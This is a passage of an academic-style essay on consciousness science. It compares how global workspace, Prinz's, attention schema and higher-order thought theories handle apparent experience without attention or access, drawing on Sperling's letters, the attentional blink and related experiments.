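In 2012 Block bet that researchers would settle within ten years whether experience requires access. They have not, and Phillips, in *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science*, doubts that better experiments would be enough. He imagines that everyone adopts the recommendations of François Stockart and colleagues for studying unconscious processing. Experimenters would measure both what people say they saw and how accurately they answer questions about it, run enough trials to detect weak effects, and include trials with no stimulus to measure people's bias. Some people would still answer better than chance while saying they saw nothing, and researchers would still disagree about whether those people had a faint experience or none.

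Graded ratings can reduce the problem of the criterion. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* describes the Perceptual Awareness Scale. People who have seen barely visible images help to define its steps, which run from no experience to a clear one. Someone who had only a brief glimpse can say so instead of choosing between yes and no. Phillips accepts that this would bring some agreement about weak experiences. But the problem remains, because people still have to decide how much of an impression deserves each rating. Researchers also cannot use the ratings to decide between sensory and cognitive theories, because both can account for all of them.

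Phillips thinks researchers should pay more attention to basic questions about evidence, including whether only people's reports about their own experience can show what they experienced. If only those reports can, people who denied noticing a red line and then picked the correct side did not experience it, provided their denials were accurate. If answers about the world, such as which side the line was on, can also express experience, some of these people may have seen the line.

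## What attention-dependent theories can say about the cases

When someone seems to experience a thing without attending to it, a theorist who thinks that experience requires attention can reply that the person may not have experienced it, or may have been giving it some attention. The strength of either reply depends on what attention is supposed to do, and the main theories differ about that.

### From a local signal to a broadcast

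Global workspace theory began as a psychological proposal by Bernard Baars. Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache developed it into a theory about neurons. Dehaene (2026), in *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, a lecture course, gives the example of a driver who suddenly realises that the fuel warning light is on. On the theory, this takes four steps:

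1. **Local processing.** Specialised circuits in the driver's visual areas register the light's colour, shape and position. Many such circuits work at the same time, and none of this is conscious yet.
2. **Selection.** Attention amplifies the signal from the light at the expense of others. The driver may be checking the dashboard, or the light may attract attention automatically.
3. **Ignition.** If the signal is strong enough to reach frontal and parietal areas, they send signals back that strengthen it further. Above a threshold, the activity suddenly sustains itself and suppresses its rivals. Below the threshold, it dies away.
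4. **Broadcast.** Neurons with long connections carry the information to the systems for speech, memory, evaluation and action. The driver can now mention the light, remember it and plan to stop for petrol.

In *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020) report that brain activity usually starts to differ between seen and unseen stimuli after 200 to 300 milliseconds. Before that, it can be the same whether or not the person goes on to see the stimulus.

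None of this explains why ignition should be an experience. In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, Dehaene and Naccache (2001) propose that the global availability of information is what we experience as a conscious state, which would leave nothing further to explain. Block rejects this identification, and the four steps alone give him no reason to accept it.

If experience is global availability, a machine could in principle have it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss Anthropic researchers' finding that the company's language model, Claude, has a small set of internal representations that it can report and use flexibly in reasoning. They see a close parallel with the workspace, but note that nobody has fully demonstrated ignition in Claude and that it lacks a body and a lasting memory of events. Mudrik and colleagues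 hold that an artificial system could have access to its internal states without experiencing anything.

### Strong enough, but not selected

A signal can fail to reach the workspace because it is too weak or because attention is elsewhere. In *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*, Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006) call the first case subliminal and the second preconscious.

| State | Signal | Attention | Activity in the brain | Can the person report it? |
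|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal | Weak or cut short | Present or absent | Brief, and soon dies away | No |
| Preconscious | Strong | Directed elsewhere | Strong, with feedback loops in sensory areas but no ignition | Only if attention turns to it in time |
| Conscious | Strong | Present | Ignition and broadcast | Yes |

Some of the evidence for the preconscious state comes from the attentional blink, in which people who are busy with one target often miss another that follows a fraction of a second later. In one experiment, visual areas responded strongly to a missed word, and for about 180 milliseconds the response was almost the same as for a word people saw. Yet people gave the missed word the lowest visibility rating, the one they used when there was no word. Someone who had a faint impression but was too cautious to say yes could have chosen a slightly higher rating, so caution is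 a less likely explanation here than when people deny noticing an unexpected object.

Dehaene and colleagues describe Sperling's uncued letters as preconscious. Each letter produces a signal strong enough to become conscious, and loops within the visual areas keep it active for a few hundred milliseconds. The tone directs attention to one row, whose letters enter the workspace while the others fade. On this view, people are right that every letter was visible, in the sense that they could have seen any of them by attending to it, but they are wrong if they think they saw them all.

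The redescription fits Sperling's scores no better than Block's account does. Dehaene and colleagues also write that science cannot at this stage address whether people have experiences they cannot report. If that is right, the experiments cannot show that preconscious letters are not experienced. Dehaene and colleagues can still argue that people overestimate what they see, as people do when they miss large changes in a scene.

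The results with rectangles are harder to redescribe, because a cue still helped people four seconds after the display had gone. A preconscious store that lasts a few hundred milliseconds is too brief to explain this. In 2001, Dehaene and Naccache suggested that people need consciousness to keep information active for long after a stimulus has gone, although they allowed that sensory stores might last a few seconds. Mashour and colleagues accept that activity from unseen stimuli can last more than a second, and sometimes several, though it fades instead of igniting. The theory therefore allows for a long-lasting unconscious record of the rectangles. But the longer such records last, the less reason there is to think that durable storage requires consciousness.

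### A requirement or the usual route

According to workspace theory, experience is the broadcast of information, and attention matters because it helps information get broadcast. We can therefore ask whether information could be broadcast without attention.

Some statements of the theory rule this out. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, a study that recorded from inside the skull, lists three conditions that visual information must meet to become conscious. Visual areas must represent it explicitly, the signal must be strong and long enough to reach the frontal and parietal areas, and the incoming signal and amplification by top-down attention must together produce ignition. But if people perceive only what they already attend to, it is hard to see how they could notice anything unexpected. Dehaene and Naccache answer that some stimuli attract attention automatically and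 unconsciously. A single upright line among tilted ones seems to stand out at once because it draws attention.

This answer gives up the claim that experience requires deliberate attention, and another part of the theory weakens the requirement further. Mashour and colleagues say that the workspace can ignite spontaneously when a person is at rest, with no stimulus or task. A stray thought might come to mind this way without anyone having directed attention to it. If this happens, the things people perceive usually enter the workspace through top-down attention, but broadcast itself does not depend on it.

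Dehaene still maintains that attention is necessary, but he defines it much more broadly. In his lecture, attention means whatever systems let the brain select one of the many contents available to it. These selections form a pyramid, and the last one controls entry to the workspace. The stray thought then counts as attended because it passed the final selection. On this definition, the requirement follows from the workspace's limited capacity, since nothing can enter without being chosen over something else. Experiments that draw attention away from a stimulus do not test this broader requirement, because they manipulate earlier selections.

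Diffuse attention seems to be enough to broadcast content to the workspace. That content could be a single letter, but it could also be that there are rows of letters, that their colours vary a lot, or that the scene contains an animal. A workspace theorist can therefore accept that people have experience outside focal attention and still reject overflow. This is a natural reading of the experiment with coloured letters.

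Global workspace theory is less clear about how much detail one broadcast can contain. Dehaene says that people can consciously process only one mental object at a time, whereas the usual estimate for working memory is three or four items, but that one object might be a whole scene with many parts. Until workspace theorists say how detailed such an object can be, comparing nine letters with four does not test their theory directly. If one broadcast could include nine letter shapes, as Carruthers's version of the theory might allow, they could accept that all nine of Sperling's letters were accessed.

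### Available to working memory but not stored there

In Jesse Prinz's theory, experience arises at an intermediate stage of perception. The visual system first registers edges and patches of colour, then represents whole shapes as they appear from where the person is, and finally recognises kinds of object regardless of viewpoint. Prinz places experience at the middle stage because we see things from a particular position, such as a cup from one side and at a certain distance. These intermediate representations become conscious when attention makes them available to working memory.

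Attention can make something available to working memory without working memory storing it. People who spread their attention over Sperling's display might therefore make all twelve letters available, even though working memory takes in only four. Prinz could then accept overflow in the narrow sense, agreeing with Block that people experience more than working memory holds, and still insist that they experience nothing without attention.

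On Prinz's theory, a letter is conscious only if attention has already made it available to working memory, not if attention merely could do so. It is difficult to test whether the letters met this condition. A late cue draws attention to a letter, so people could report the letter after the cue whether or not it was already available.

Critics have mostly attacked the theory's other claim, that attention to an intermediate representation is enough for experience. *What makes us conscious of our own agency?* argues that people can attend to objects they are not conscious of, citing experiments by Norman and colleagues. Prinz can reply that a cue may speed up the processing of an unseen object without making it available to working memory. This reply is consistent, but it means that faster responses at a cued location, a standard laboratory sign of attention, do not show attention as he defines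 it.

Soto and colleagues' experiment, in which people could compare the tilt of a grating they said they had not seen, is harder for Prinz to explain. If working memory held the tilt, the tilt must have been available to working memory, so on his theory people should have experienced it. Prinz would have to say that some other store held the information, that the information was not at the intermediate level, or that people had a faint experience they did not report. The effect was small, but even a small effect raises this problem if it is real.

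Neither objection bears on the claim that attention is necessary for experience. That claim would be false only if people experienced something that attention had not made available.

### The brain's model of its own attention

*The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) describes attention as a competition between signals, which both strong stimuli and a person's goals can influence. A complicated process is easier to control with a simple model of it. For example, the brain's model of the body, called the body schema, tracks where the limbs are but leaves out how muscles contract. The paper proposes that the brain also has a simplified model of its own attention, and that this model is what we call awareness.

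Suppose someone is looking at an apple. Their brain represents the apple, the person as an agent, and the person's attention to the apple. The representation of attention leaves out neurons and competing signals, so it describes attention as a kind of mental grasp with no physical workings. Together, the three representations give the person the information to judge that they are aware of the apple. Without the representation of attention, they could still process the apple's shape and colour but would have no basis for that judgement.

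Models can be wrong, so awareness does not always match attention. If attention goes to a faint stimulus and the model does not register this, the person attends to the stimulus without being aware of it. Graziano and Webb predict that attention of this kind will be hard to control, and they describe two experiments that support the prediction. In one, a cue on one side of a screen meant that a target would probably appear on the other. People could move their attention across when they were aware of the cue, but when they were unaware of it, their attention stayed on the cue's side. In the other, people did a letter task while dots moved nearby, and the dots disrupted the task most when the movement was too weak to notice.

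These results link awareness with control, but they don't favour this theory over workspace theory. Dehaene and Naccache cite a similar experiment in which people named a colour just after seeing the word "red" or "green". The word usually named the other colour, so people could use it to predict the right answer, but they did so only when they could see the word. Workspace theorists say this is because a strategy needs information that many systems share.

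The opposite mistake would be awareness without attention, in which the model registers attention to something the person is not attending to. Graziano and Webb think this is unlikely, because attention may be needed to connect the model with a representation of the object, and an unattended signal may be too weak to report. But they say the theory does not entirely rule it out. A convincing case of experience without attention would therefore not refute the theory, as long as the brain had represented the object as attended.

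The theory also suggests why Sperling's viewers thought they had seen everything. If the brain modelled their attention as covering the whole display, they would judge that they were aware of all of it, even if no individual letter was linked to the model. To test this explanation, researchers would need to find out what the model represented without relying on viewers' reports.

### Thoughts about one's own states

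One can reject overflow without holding that experience requires attention. On David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious only if the person has a suitable thought that they are in that state. Someone consciously sees red when they see red and also represent themselves as seeing it. They need not think this deliberately or concentrate on the red thing.

A higher-order thought gives a person cognitive access to their own state. Brown (2014), in *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition*, points out that this access differs from storage in working memory. A higher-order theorist can therefore accept that people experience more letters or rectangles than working memory holds, provided that their higher-order thoughts are equally detailed. The theorist must still deny that people have experiences without such thoughts.

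Brown also shows how the theory fits a sparse view. Someone looking at a box through a dirty window sees the box but cannot read the writing on it. Similarly, a person may be aware of being in a detailed visual state, but only in some respects. They would be aware of seeing rectangles but not of each rectangle's orientation, although their visual system had registered it. Brown cites an experiment by Michael Silverman and Arien Mack, which suggests that details can affect people who are not aware of the effect. When people missed a change between two displays, both the old shape and the new one influenced their later responses, but when they noticed the change, only the new shape did.

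Block's doubts about unconscious storage rest on experiments with masked stimuli. Brown replies that people were not aware of seeing those stimuli at all, whereas they were aware of seeing the rectangles and were unaware only of some details. The second kind of state may well hold more information.

In a 2011 blog post, *Cognitive Access*, Brown also argued that the denial of overflow should be the default. An experience is always an experience for someone, and in his view only a cognitive representation of oneself explains this. Block replied in the comments that intuitions about how experiences belong to a subject are notoriously obscure. He thought it better to tentatively accept the evidence for experience without access and look for another account of that relation, and he added that the mere possibility of access might be enough. Block's answer seems reasonable, because the higher-order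 explanation is one of the theories under dispute.

The theory's flexibility is a weakness when we ask what people experienced in a given experiment, because it fits either answer. Their thoughts could have been detailed, so that they experienced every letter, or vague, so that they experienced only a vague grid. To make a prediction, researchers would need an independent measure of these thoughts. Brown suggests interfering with the brain areas that produce them while leaving sensory processing unchanged. If the theory is right, this should alter what people experience. But the same areas may be involved in judging and reporting experience, so a change in people's reports would be hard to interpret.

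### The theories compared

The table gives what seems the most natural verdict of each theory on what people experienced. A theorist could sometimes defend a different one.

| Case | Global workspace | Prinz | Attention schema | Higher-order thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sperling's uncued letters, before the tone | Letters of some kind | Specific letters, if diffuse attention made them available | Letters, in as much detail as the brain linked to its model | Letters, in as much detail as the thought included |
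| Colours in uncued rows | Their variety | Their variety, and any colours made available | Their variety, and any colours linked to the model | Their variety, and any colours the thought included |
| Animals beside a letter task | An animal, with diffuse attention | An animal, with diffuse attention | An animal, if modelled as attended | An animal, with or without attention |
| Red line that people denied noticing | Nothing, unless it was briefly broadcast | Nothing, unless it was available | Nothing, if the model missed it | Nothing, without a thought of seeing it |
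| Hiss that people noticed only when it stopped | Nothing until it stopped | Nothing, unless it was available | Nothing, if the model missed it | Nothing, without a thought of hearing it |
| Anna's anger during the meeting | Her colleague's offence, and perhaps no anger | No bodily feeling of anger | Her colleague, as the object of her attention | Whatever state she took herself to be in |
| Children without most of their cortex | Nothing without a workspace | Nothing without working memory | Nothing without a model of attention | Nothing without thoughts about their own states |

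The last row is the hardest for the theories to explain, because all four face Prinz's difficulty with the children. Either the children do not feel their laughter, or what remains of their brains can do something that most researchers associate with the cortex.

The next table gives each theorist's reply to the harder cases and what would still be difficult to explain.

| Theory | Reply to apparent experience without attention or access | Cost of the reply | Result that would be hard to absorb |
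|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | The detail was preconscious, or diffuse attention let a summary through | Unconscious stores that last for seconds, and a looser idea of attention | Near the threshold, brain responses that grow smoothly instead of falling into two groups |
| Prinz | The detail was available but not stored | Experience exceeds working memory, and standard signs of attention become unreliable | Storage in working memory of something the person clearly did not experience |
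| Attention schema | The brain modelled its attention wrongly | A need to measure the model apart from reports | People control attention equally well whether or not they are aware of what attracts it |
| Higher-order thought | The person's thought left out the detail, or included it | Few predictions about how much people experience | Experience stays the same when the higher-order thought changes |

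### Widening what counts as attention

The results most relevant to attention can refute only some versions of the claim that experience requires it. The colours outside the cued row and the animals beside the letter task count against a requirement for focal attention, but a theorist who includes diffuse attention can explain both. One who includes automatic attention can also explain the case of a pianist effortlessly absorbed in music. Graziano and Webb also count competition between signals at the earliest stages of vision as attention, even in the circuits of the eye. If any success in this competition were enough for attention, everything people see would involve attention, and so would much that they don't see.

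Lopez and Montemayor (2025), in *The Integrated Information Theory Needs Attention*, argue that attention is not sufficient for consciousness, but that every form of consciousness needs some form of attention. They apply this to experience itself as well as to access, and they allow that "attention" may name a family of related processes. They cite evidence that attention affects fragile memory, but this does not show that fragile memory needs attention or that it is conscious. To refute their claim, a critic would have to find an experience that involves no form of attention, since a different form might serve in each case.

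In *Phenomenal awareness can emerge without attention*, Aru and Bachmann (2013) discuss afterimages, dreams and magnetic stimulation of the brain, and dispute that consciousness always results from attention. But they accept that evidence for experience without bottom-up attention is missing or too controversial. *Introduction to research topic*, an editorial from the same period, notes that some theorists extend the attention requirement to smell and memory, and offers peripheral vision as an everyday counterexample. Peripheral vision is a good counterexample to the claim that experience requires focal attention, but it does not refute a requirement for diffuse attention, because people can spread their attention over the edges of a scene.

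The dual-task experiments have the same limitation in reverse. *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* concludes that attention is important but that the results do not show that it is strictly necessary. The graded awareness found in that study is also a difficulty for workspace theorists, who expect a content either to enter the workspace or to stay out. Dehaene and Naccache now say that a content is either in the workspace or not, but that contents in the workspace can vary in intensity. To test this, researchers would have to distinguish a faint content that has entered from one that has not.

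Workspace theorists have a similar difficulty with the P3b, the late brain response they once considered the most consistent sign of ignition. In some experiments, the P3b was missing when people had no task involving a stimulus, even though they reported having seen the stimulus. Mashour and colleagues reply that the stimuli may have been preconscious, meaning visible but not seen, and they regard the matter as unresolved. The reply may be correct, but if a missing P3b always means that the stimulus was preconscious, no such experiment can show that people are conscious of a stimulus without a P3b.

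The claim that experience requires attention is easier to test if theorists say in advance how they will measure attention. For example, Dehaene suggests that people who notice an unexpected image while tracking moving dots probably switch their attention away from the dots. If so, they should make more tracking errors just after the image appears than people who miss it. If they don't, a theorist could still argue that tracking left them enough spare attention to notice the image, but would have to say how much is enough. People should then stop noticing the image when the tracking task is made hard enough to leave less than that amount.

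Even a successful test of this kind would not decide between access and overflow. Mudrik and colleagues point out that attention affects perception before, during and after the visual system organises what it receives. Attention might be necessary for experience because it helps organise sensory information, or because it gives other systems access to it. If only the first were true, people could need attention for every experience and still experience more than they access.
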